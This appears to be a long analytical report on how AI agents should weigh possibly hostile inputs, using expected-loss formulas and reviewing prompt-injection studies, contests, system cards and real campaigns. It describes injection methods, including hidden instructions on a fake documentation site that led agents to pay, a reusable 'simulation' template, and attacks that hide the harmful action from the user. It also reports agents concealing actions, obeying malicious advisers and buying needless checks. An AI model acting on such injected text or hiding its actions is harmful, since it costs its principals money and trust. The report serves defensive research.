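Suppose 1% of suppliers have recently changed banks. A supplier that has changed banks has a 90% chance of sending an email about it, and one that hasn't never sends one. A reader with complete trust who receives such an email will be certain that the supplier has changed banks. If the reader's trust is only 99.9%, and the other possible source sends such an email half the time whether or not the supplier has changed banks, the probability that the supplier has changed banks is about 95%.

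If honest suppliers sent these emails only 9% of the time, a fully trusting reader would still be certain, but the wary reader's estimate would fall to 65%. To a reader who isn't fully trusting, a message is more suspicious if an honest source would rarely send it. Noor and Yang give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money.

An agent that is 95% sure of the change could reasonably note it in the supplier's file, but if it paid on that belief, it would lose about $500 per email on average, given the earlier G and L. The agent should discount a belief according to how likely the message is to be false, and when deciding whether to act, it should also account for the stakes. An injected instruction may not contain a claim to believe or doubt, so discounting beliefs offers no protection against it.

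A company can sometimes limit an agent's actions without trying to change its beliefs. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies trading agents that read financial news, and reproduces its planted-information attack on four models from three vendors. It recommends, among other things, a control outside the model that limits how much any single unverified item can change the portfolio. Even if the agent fully believed a false report, it could risk only a small part of the money on it.

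### When the check can be wrong

A phone call is not a perfect check. The number on file may be out of date, or the person who answers may confirm the change without looking it up. Suppose a check passes every honest email but also passes a share f of the forgeries. Checking is then worth

(1 − q)G − qfL − c

The agent should start checking at almost the same q as before, c/((1 − f)L), but start refusing at a much lower q than before, (G − c)/(G + fL).

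| Share of forgeries that pass the check | Value of checking when q is 5% | Refuse when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16.00 | 85% |
| 0.1% | $15.50 | 57% |
| 1% | $11.00 | 14% |
| 3.2% | $0 | 5% |
| 5% | −$9.00 | 3.3% |

So a call that catches 95% of forgeries is worse than no call if the agent then pays every invoice that passes. False alarms matter much less. Wrongly failing one honest supplier in five would lower the call's value by $3.80, while passing one forgery in five would lower it by $100.

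The larger the possible loss, the better the check has to be. With f at 1% and G still at $20, the call stops being worthwhile when L reaches $32,000. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result, the closest existing rule for LLM agents. It covers an agent relying on stored information, such as a customer's address, that may be out of date. As the possible loss grows, the agent's best choice changes from acting to checking, and then to declining without checking, because even a favourable answer from an imperfect check would leave too much risk. If the check is perfect and cheap enough, checking remains the best choice however large the possible loss.

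Wang and colleagues also built a system on this basis. When they changed only the size of the possible loss, it checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It let through no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let through 64.2%. In a second test environment, a simplified version of the system still approved a harmful action in 7.9% of cases. The errors in these tests came from outdated or altered records, and an adversary who chooses which record to falsify could be harder to stop.

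The share of forgeries that pass may also depend on how many checks the company orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who have to confirm too many actions start to approve them mechanically. In the invoice example, if f rose from 1% to 5% as a result, the value of a call would fall from $11 to −$9. Calls about trivial messages would then cost more than $3 each, because they would make the important calls less reliable.

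Quick automatic checks could reduce the number of calls. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a language model whose answers can go through a quick, unreliable check or a slow, reliable one. They show that the best policy accepts an answer if its score on the quick check is high enough, rejects it if the score is low enough, and uses the slow check in between. This saves much effort only if the scores match the true probabilities and are often close to 0 or 1.

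That second condition is hard to meet when the stakes are high. Suppose a scan clears every honest email and one forgery in ten. If an email about bank details passes the scan, q falls from 5% to about 0.5%, still well above the 0.03% threshold for skipping the call. To get below that, the agent would need evidence about 175 times as likely to accompany an honest email as a forged one.

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm also sends a small random share of the answers it would have accepted or rejected to the slow check, because it can adjust its thresholds only when it sees that check's reliable result. Occasional phone checks on emails that an agent would otherwise have obeyed or refused let the agent adjust its own thresholds in the same way.

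### Getting q from a detector

Many companies would rather take q from software that scores messages for signs of an attack. The score can be badly off if the developer trained the detector on a different mix of messages from the one it now scores. Elkan derived a correction for this. If half the training set was hostile, the true odds are the detector's odds multiplied by the odds of hostility in the new setting. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes a probability of 32% for an email from a group in which 5% are hostile, and 0.9% for one from a group in which 0.1% are.

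The correction assumes that hostile and honest messages look the same as they did in training, and that only their proportions have changed. This assumption may fail in the invoice example if the detector was trained on general email. If the detector gives a high score partly because an email mentions a new bank account, and the agent then multiplies by the odds for emails about new bank accounts, the agent counts the same evidence twice.

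Attackers can break the assumption on purpose. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses resources to examine each feature of a message, much as an agent does to run a check, and should examine a feature only if the expected benefit exceeds the value of those resources. The spammer also uses resources to change a message, and stops when further changes would take more than getting through is worth.

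In one experiment, a standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter that accounted for this tactic missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164. Examining the words of an email costs almost nothing, so the experiments did not test the part of the theory about paying for information. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knew the other's costs, which a company and a forger generally would not.

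## How often are inputs hostile, and how often do attacks succeed?

The rule for acting, checking or refusing needs an estimate of q, the hostile share of inputs that make the same request. When an agent only reads an input, the rule also needs the chance that an attack in it takes effect, because many injected instructions fail. Call that chance a. If a failed attack neither helps nor harms the principal, the expected loss from reading is q × a × L, and replacing L with aL in the earlier rule gives a new limit. An agent that cannot check should read the input only if

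q < G / (G + aL)

In the earlier web page example, a good summary is worth $1 and an injected payment could cost $10,000. If every injection works, the agent should read the page only if q is below 0.01%. If one in a hundred works, the limit rises to about 1%.

Google and several security firms have looked for hostile text in real use, which gives evidence on q. The evidence on a comes from competition organisers and AI developers, who have measured how often attacks work in tests.

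### Hostile text on the web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases typical of indirect prompt injection. It then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious text and check whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google did not publish the counts behind that percentage, so the share of pages that were malicious can't be calculated from it. Each monthly snapshot of the archive holds 2 to 3 billion pages. If the number of malicious pages rose from 100 to 132, the share by the end would be about one in 19 million, but if it rose from 100,000 to 132,000, the share would be about one in 19,000.

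The malicious category is also narrower than "hostile" as used here. It covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google put other injections in separate categories, including pranks that change an assistant's tone, site owners' guidance on summarising their pages, and instructions to recommend one business over its rivals. Those instructions are hostile to anyone whose agent is choosing a supplier. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, which would waste the principal's resources without stealing anything.

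Most of the injection text a simple search found was harmless because it appeared in research papers, security articles and teaching material. An agent that refused every page containing such text would mostly refuse pages about prompt injection.

The scan missed other attacks. Common Crawl doesn't include private email or sites that require a login or forbid crawling, which rules out most social media. Searching for known phrases can miss injections with unusual wording, and a page can mislead an agent with a false price without containing an injection.

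Most of the attacks Google found were crude. Individual site owners seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks, and few used the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Google expects this to change, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

### Prompts and traps

A figure from the security company Check Point looks more like the share of inputs that are hostile. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. The company interprets this as a sign of more indirect injection, since long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in content or target agents.

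Length is only indirect evidence of where a payload came from, though, and a detection is not a confirmed attack. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest prompt in 200, false alarms would account for about half of a 1% detection rate. The rate is also counted per prompt, and a single prompt may lead an agent to read dozens of pages or emails. The same report's higher figure, 4% of prompts being "high-risk", concerns employees exposing company data to AI tools, not attacks on those tools.

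Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns. In one, a scammer built a fake documentation site for a Python software library and filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches for that library. Text hidden from human visitors told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The scammer had ten code repositories pointing to similar sites. The site's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than $3, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. So there is no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory paid.

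Zscaler then built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with 26 language models. The agent made the payment when it ran on four of the models (15%). That figure is a share of models, not of attempts, and it comes from one site.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents that the fake site was the official one. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other sources that didn't include the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. The attack's measured success rate would therefore depend heavily on what else the agent was reading.

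The $3 price is a problem for the rule, because a $3 phone call can never be worthwhile when it can save at most $3. An attacker who asks for less than a check costs will therefore never face one, and the agent can only pay or refuse. A cap on total spending would help, because the scammer needs many small payments to make much money.

### From published counts to one agent's inputs

The rates from Google's archive and Check Point's prompts are averages over inputs that a particular agent may never see. Even if only one in 19,000 web pages is malicious, a developer's agent that searches for the library in the Zscaler case will land on the scammer's page if it ranks first, and q for that result is close to 100%. Attackers choose where to put their text, just as informed traders choose when to trade, so the average rate is a poor guide to the risk from a page that someone placed where the agent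 would find it.

Email has the same problem. The Microsoft campaign described earlier involved more than a million messages, but a company can't calculate a hostile share from that figure without knowing how many honest invoices its accounts payable department received over the same period.

A company can estimate q for its own agent by recording what its checks find. In the earlier example, 8 of 160 requests to change bank details (5%) were forged. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 9.6%. That is precise enough for the decision, because the agent should ask for a phone call whenever q is between 0.03% and 85%.

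Such records can rarely justify skipping the call, because few companies will ever have enough of them. Even if all 160 requests had been genuine, the true share of forgeries could still be as high as 1.9%. To be 95% confident that q was below 0.03%, the company would need about 10,000 genuine requests in a row, and it would have to assume that forgers will behave as they have in the past.

### A public competition

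The largest recent test of success rates was a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time.

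Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one part of the material it would read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack generally counted as a success only if it triggered the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

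All 13 models failed at least some of the time. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. It also varied with the type of agent:

| Type of agent | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Calls tools, such as email or shopping services | 4.82% |
| Operates a screen with mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Writes and runs code | 2.51% |

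Individual models differ from these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were both most vulnerable when operating a screen, at 16.2% and 1.1% respectively. The lower rate for coding may partly reflect the test itself. Dziemian and colleagues took the coding conversations from real transcripts, which they suggest may resemble the material developers use in safety training.

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks. Among the 13 models, those with higher scores on a difficult science test tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, although the two models had nearly the same science score.

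Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because the attackers knew more than a stranger sending an email would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

Two features of the count, however, make the published rates understate the risk. The first is that an attack counts as successful only if the agent also conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action only about a quarter of the time, so its published 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If an agent pays a thief, mentioning it afterwards doesn't reduce the loss unless someone reads the reply in time to stop the transfer.

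The average also includes attempts by beginners and early drafts of attacks. Participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded, four times the rate per attempt. A professional who tests an attack before using it will succeed more often than the average attempt does.

In a follow-up test, the organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model, including the models they had originally worked on. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against the most vulnerable model and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Most attacks that had originally succeeded against weaker models failed against the stronger ones.

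One participant's template, which presents the agent's task as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models after small changes in wording. Losses from such an attack will be clustered in time, because companies whose agents use the same model could all be hit in the same week. A company that set aside enough money for the average loss could still run short.

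An earlier and larger contest produced similar totals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) counts over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or about 3.4%. It also reports that attackers who tried to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time through third-party content and 7.8% of the time by addressing the agent directly. With a selected set of strong attacks, one attempt was enough to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the situations tested, and for most models ten attempts were enough in nearly all of them.

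### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in the system cards that accompany its models, and the rates vary widely by task. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

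Even 200 failed attacks do not establish that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1.5% and attempts were independent, about one in twenty series of 200 attempts would still contain no success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Later Anthropic models did much better on some tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attack attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time when that model operated a screen, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. In browser tests without safeguards, the notes report one success in 148. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

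But reported success rates have not fallen steadily. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June 2026 card, an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, and 0.41% against the newer model. The rate for Opus 4.8 is higher than the 0% for Opus 4.6, but a better attacker or a harder test could explain the difference.

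Attacks on a browser agent from Anthropic succeeded far more often than the one in 148 above. VentureBeat's article on a card that followed Claude Opus 4.7 gives a success rate of 31.5% per attempt before safeguards took effect. Anthropic measured this in 129 browser environments, using an attacker that adapted to the model's behavior. The article contrasts this with a robustness score of 0.963 from known attacks on a single type of task. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a model can score well on known attacks and still fail against one written for it.

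Other developers disclose less. The same article says that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to injection without giving a number. Google's more recent *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists changes in training, safeguards while the model is running, and monitoring after launch. An attack success rate for the model alone would not apply to a service that uses all of these protections, nor would the service's rate apply to a company that builds its own agent on the model.

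To find out how much of a difference in results comes from the model, a tester has to hold the attacker, the task and the safeguards constant. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method that uses an adaptive attacker and changes one variable at a time. Until developers report results this way, a company is better off testing its own agent than taking a number from a system card.

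### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten attempts, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500. Even at this low rate, an attacker who can send a few messages a day is likely to succeed within weeks.

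Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can be very inaccurate. The table shows the formula's results for the single-attempt rates of three Anthropic models, including the Opus 4.5 figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite.

| Model and test | Rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
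| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Mythos Preview, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 100 | 45% | 4.8% |

The notes on Mythos Preview are inconsistent. Elsewhere they give a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt, but even that would imply about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

The measured figures are lower because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent faces 100 situations. In five of them each attempt has a 20% chance of working, and in the other 95 no attempt ever works, so the average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all five weak situations and in none of the rest. That is 5% of situations, whereas a 1% chance per attempt in every situation would give 63%.

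The public competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If these had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. The participants broke 13, or 35%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they broke all 37.

The average rate therefore matters less to a company than whether its own agent is in one of the weak situations. In the example above, a company has a 5% chance of being in serious trouble and a 95% chance of being safe, and it can test its agent to find out which. The formula gives a reasonable upper estimate when attempts differ only by chance, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than that.

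The chance of at least one success is the right measure when a single success does all the damage, as when an attacker steals a customer database. When each success costs money separately, the company should use the expected number of successes instead. A hundred attempts at 1% each produce one success on average, so if each success costs $10,000, the expected loss is $10,000. Using the 63% chance of at least one success would give $6,300, which is too low because it counts multiple successes as one.

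### How wide is the range of q?

Depending on the input, q could range from less than one in a million to nearly one. The low end would fit a random page from the archived web if Google's unpublished counts were small. The high end fits a search result that a scammer built to target that search. Check Point's figure of just under 1% falls between them, but it is a detection rate and is measured per prompt rather than per input.

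This uncertainty hardly matters for the invoice email, because a phone call is the best choice over such a wide range of q. The competition's success rates do not change this, because they measure how often agents follow injected instructions. A forged change of bank details works if the agent simply believes it, and an agent whose job is to pay invoices may believe it every time.

The web page is harder, because no check is worth its cost there. With a payment tool switched on, G at $1 and L at $10,000, the limit on q depends on which success rate applies:

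| Chance that an injection works (a) | Where the figure comes from | Read the page only if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | Mythos Preview, operating a screen, one attempt | 2.3% |
| 3.2% | Average attempt in the 2026 competition | 0.3% |
| 31.5% | Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards | 0.03% |
| 100% | Every injection works | 0.01% |

At a hostile share of 1%, the agent should read the page if the first rate applies and refuse it in the other three cases. At one in 19,000, it should read the page in all four. Neither q nor a is known well enough to choose between these outcomes for an unfamiliar page.

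The company can avoid this choice by removing the payment tool while the agent reads, which restores the earlier limit of about 17%. That limit is far above any plausible share for ordinary pages, but too low for a search result that an attacker has planted.

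## Do today's agents discount unreliable inputs in proportion to the risk?

An agent that discounted inputs in proportion to the risk would discount them more when the source is weaker, when a mistake would do more harm, and when an attacker would be likely to make the same request. Today's agents only partly do this. Some models follow strangers' advice too readily, and some run checks that aren't worthwhile. The most common fault, though, is basing doubt on the wrong features of an input, such as its wording or how often it repeats a claim, which an attacker can usually choose.

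### Measuring a discount

Most agents produce text or a tool call, so an observer sees only the action they chose. If injected text raises the chance of a harmful action from 1% to 40%, the agent will usually still do something else, and the attack will seem to have had no effect. Software that reports a probability for every possible action avoids this problem. A researcher can run the same case with and without the injected text and measure its influence by how much the probabilities change, which would be zero if the agent discounted the text completely.

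In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) measured this in Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text. Jev picks an action from a list the developer supplies and reports a probability for each action. Wu and Lim combined 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks to rebuild 510 cases from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of injected tool results. In the main tests, Jev could finish the user's task, call the user's tool again, or call the tool the attacker wanted.

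The original attack text raised the probability of the attacker's action by 4.3 percentage points on average, but Jev chose that action in only 9 cases (1.8%). Adding an order to ignore all previous instructions lowered the probability by 3.2 points compared with the plain request, and with that order Jev never chose the attacker's action. Jev apparently discounts the familiar wording of an attack, which helps only while attackers use it.

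Wu and Lim then let a simulated attacker see the probabilities and try up to 24 rewrites per case. They tested the best version five more times and counted a success if Jev chose the attacker's action at least three times. Successes rose from 9 cases to 18. They were concentrated where the safe action had only a small lead under the original attack, or where the attacker had written most of the tool result:

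| Safe action's initial lead | Attacker's text inside a larger result | Attacker's text makes up most of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or less | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| More than 10 points | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

The goal in all 13 successes in the middle column was to have emergency services sent out. A small lead may be reasonable for such a request. Ignoring a real emergency does great harm, so G is large and the agent can tolerate a higher q. But that tolerance also makes a false emergency a good choice for an attacker.

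These probabilities show how much influence a text has, but always taking the most probable action ignores how serious a mistake would be. A developer could instead use the probabilities to require a bigger lead for changing a bank account than for filing a note, though Wu and Lim did not test such a rule. They also didn't put useful advice in the same place as the attacks, so Jev's small shifts could reflect a discount on hostile text or a weak response to tool results in general. The study covers one version of one model and only the first decision after the attack, and the analysis of leads was exploratory.

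### Which sources models believe

Models give more weight to some sources than to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. They attributed each table to a fictional source and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts.

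That ranking is sensible, but repetition overturned it. When a table from a single social media account appeared twice, all 13 models preferred its claim to the government's. When two accounts shared one table, so that the text appeared only once, the models still preferred the government's claim. They responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

A forger can exploit both habits by using an official-sounding name and repeating the claim. The forged email thread in the campaign Microsoft described similarly repeated the invoice's story without adding an independent source. In one small model, extra training and a changed prompt cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while preserving most of the original ranking. However, the study used older models, which had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step.

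*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that models express more trust in people whose descriptions suggest competence, benevolence and integrity, but a stranger can write such a description too. Models can also use a track record, which is harder to fake, although an attacker can build up a good one before exploiting it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models the past answers of four peers, and most of the models identified the most reliable peer more than 90% of the time on a standard knowledge test.

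Even when models spot an adversary, they may also distrust honest partners. In the repeated negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents accepted 15% to 28% of an adversary's proposals and 48% to 60% of honest partners' proposals, counting only those that were better for the agent than no deal. Most of the agents' distrust was directed at the adversary. But when one model rated its partners against a rubric, only 27% to 30% of its votes on distrusted partners concerned the adversary, and most of the rest concerned honest agents who bargained hard. An agent like this might distrust a supplier for being firm about unpaid invoices.

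### Corrections and false corrections

An agent that never changes its mind is hard to manipulate but also impossible to correct. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests how seven models respond when simulated users challenge their answers, both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. It measures how readily each model gives in overall and, separately, how much more readily the model gives in when the user is right.

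Llama 3.3 70B gave in to at least 96% of both valid and invalid challenges, so it corrected nearly all its errors but also abandoned nearly all its correct answers. Two versions of GPT-6 Luna did best, with discrimination scores from 1.5 to 1.8, and gave in to wrong users at most 25% of the time. A model with a score of 1.65 and no overall bias toward accepting or rejecting challenges would accept about 80% of valid ones and 20% of invalid ones.

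If right and wrong users are equally common, a challenge that such a model accepts is therefore about four times as likely to have come from a user who was right as from one who was wrong. The invoice agent needed a ratio of about 175 to skip the phone call. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even the better models' judgment is not nearly reliable enough to replace the call.

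When users cited a textbook that the models could not consult, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented otherwise, so a model that recognised real titles could have used the citation to tell which users were right. More forceful wording had little effect on most models but made both GPT-6 models less likely to give in.

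### The same figures in another form

An input can also mislead an agent without making a request or disputing an answer. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which two or three competing firms each let a language model set their prices. They changed what one firm's agent read about the market. Some changes altered only the presentation, such as writing a rival's price of 1.47 as "147 cents" or listing the firms in a different order. Others added a sentence of commentary, for example that the market was stagnating and demand was weakening. None told the agent what price to set. Demand in the simulation was fixed, so the commentary contained no useful information about it.

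Lee and Park scored the outcomes on an index of the firms' average profits, where 0 is the profit expected under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of firms that act together as a monopoly. The table shows some results for two-firm markets, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No attack | With the remark about stagnation | With the remark filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 |
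| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 0.36 |

Neutral sentences in the same position had much smaller effects on the three models that Lee and Park tested with them, so the added length doesn't explain the result. The new formats and orders also had effects, though not always in the same direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number formats raised the index by an average of 1.28. A few formats showed more or fewer decimal places, so they changed the information slightly as well as its appearance.

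Larger models were not consistently more resistant to attack. The errors also spread because the rival firm's agent reacted to the new prices. In two-firm markets, the rival's price moved 83% to 99% as far as the attacked firm's price.

All twelve models now have successors. The attack also assumes that someone, such as a data supplier, can edit a competitor's inputs, and Lee and Park do not claim that this happens in real markets. A remark about weak demand in a real market might also be true and useful. How much weight it deserves depends on who wrote it, which the agents could not know.

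### Whether doubt follows the stakes

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) comes closest to testing the rule for acting, checking or refusing. Chu and Huang gave seven models 324 scenarios in which the model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row. Each scenario states how the partner behaves and the penalty for each action and mistake, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

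The models' most striking mistake was buying checks that weren't worth their price. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to skip the check, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary checks would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Skipping a worthwhile check was less common. In 42 scenarios where a check was worth its price, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it 8 times and Qwen3.8 27B 5 times.

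Several models also overlooked information they could have obtained without a formal check. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was slightly worse in the short term but revealed how reliable the partner was. Sol made that move every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never. In the invoice example, an agent that made the same mistake would undervalue a small test payment, which shows whether the supplier acknowledges the money.

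Better estimates of reliability would not be enough to fix these mistakes. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones in decisions it had previously gotten right. So a developer who supplies an accurate q cannot assume that the model will apply the rule correctly. However, the partners in most scenarios were unreliable rather than adversarial, and real inputs rarely come with a list of costs.

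Agents that trade financial options illustrate the danger of not building the stakes into the system. Suppose an agent agrees to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the other party chooses to sell, and protects itself with the right to sell them at $95. It receives $100 for the combination and can lose at most $400. If it drops the protection and still receives $100, it can lose $9,900. With G at $100 and L at the maximum loss, the highest acceptable q falls from 20% to 1%. An attacker could get the agent to drop the protection with a truthful article arguing that such protection rarely pays off.

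*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses this trade as an example in its review of 26 options-trading systems, including eight interfaces that brokers offer to customers' agents. Wang and Saxena looked for safeguards that software enforces outside the model. None of the systems authenticates the sources of the text it reads, although eight instruct the model to do so. None cross-checks market data either, and only three derive measures such as an option's volatility from a pricing model.

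Limits on orders are more common. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 enforce some limit before the trade, but only 4 calculate and cap the maximum loss. A size limit would not necessarily stop the unprotected trade, because dropping the protection doesn't make the order larger. Seventeen of the 26 systems can trade without a person approving each order, and 13 can take positions with no upper limit on the loss. For those positions, the rule would forbid an agent to act on any unauthenticated input, however small its q.

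Wang and Saxena scored the systems from public code and documents and did not attack them, so a safeguard that a broker keeps private would count as missing. They also chose nine of the systems to show a range of designs, so the totals do not describe the whole market.

### When models ignore their own judgment

An agent may follow bad advice even when its model can recognize that the advice is bad. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 tasks: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, acting as an outside adviser, had the right answer and sent the agents messages as they worked. The agents did not know whether the adviser was trying to help or mislead them.

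Without advice, the models solved roughly 70% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this by 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Given these averages, and if every failure is equally bad, an agent should listen to an adviser only if the chance that it is malicious is below about a third, but the agents listened anyway.

Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the adviser's recommended action on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could distinguish the two fairly well, but their choices didn't reflect this. The researchers suggest that training models to please users may have made them too trusting, but did not test this explanation.

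They then tried two remedies, a warning that the advice might be manipulative and a program that queried the model without showing it the adviser's message. The program asked separately for the model's own choice and for a rating of the recommended action. It used the ratings to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, then decided whether to follow the model's choice or the adviser's.

| Remedy | Change with a malicious adviser | Change with a helpful adviser | Worth using if the chance of a malicious adviser is above |
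|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | +18.1 points | −15.6 points | 46% |
| Separate rating of the advice | +36.4 points | −17.2 points | 32% |

The last column follows from the other two if all failures are equally harmful. If a failure with a malicious adviser were ten times as harmful, the program would be worth using above about 5%. Its gains come mostly from ignoring the adviser. With the program, agents scored about 4 points below their unadvised score when the adviser was malicious, and only about 3 points above it when the adviser was helpful. Robinson and colleagues attribute the lost benefit of helpful advice largely to the weight the program gave to the agent's own choice, which they set high because the models already did well alone.

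Basta and colleagues also found that general caution can make models resist valid corrections as well as mistaken ones. They told three of their models to change an answer only if the reasons for changing it held up when reconsidered. When users claimed authority, Llama gave in to those who were wrong 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also gave in less often to both right and wrong users, and became no better at telling them apart.

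A specific rule worked much better. In another experiment, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer support agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models made no unauthorised changes in 960 conversations each and carried out at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule, mostly when users claimed authority. The confirmation came through a channel that users could not write to, so the models didn't have to judge how trustworthy a user sounded.

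## How should the discount change when the adversary adapts to it?

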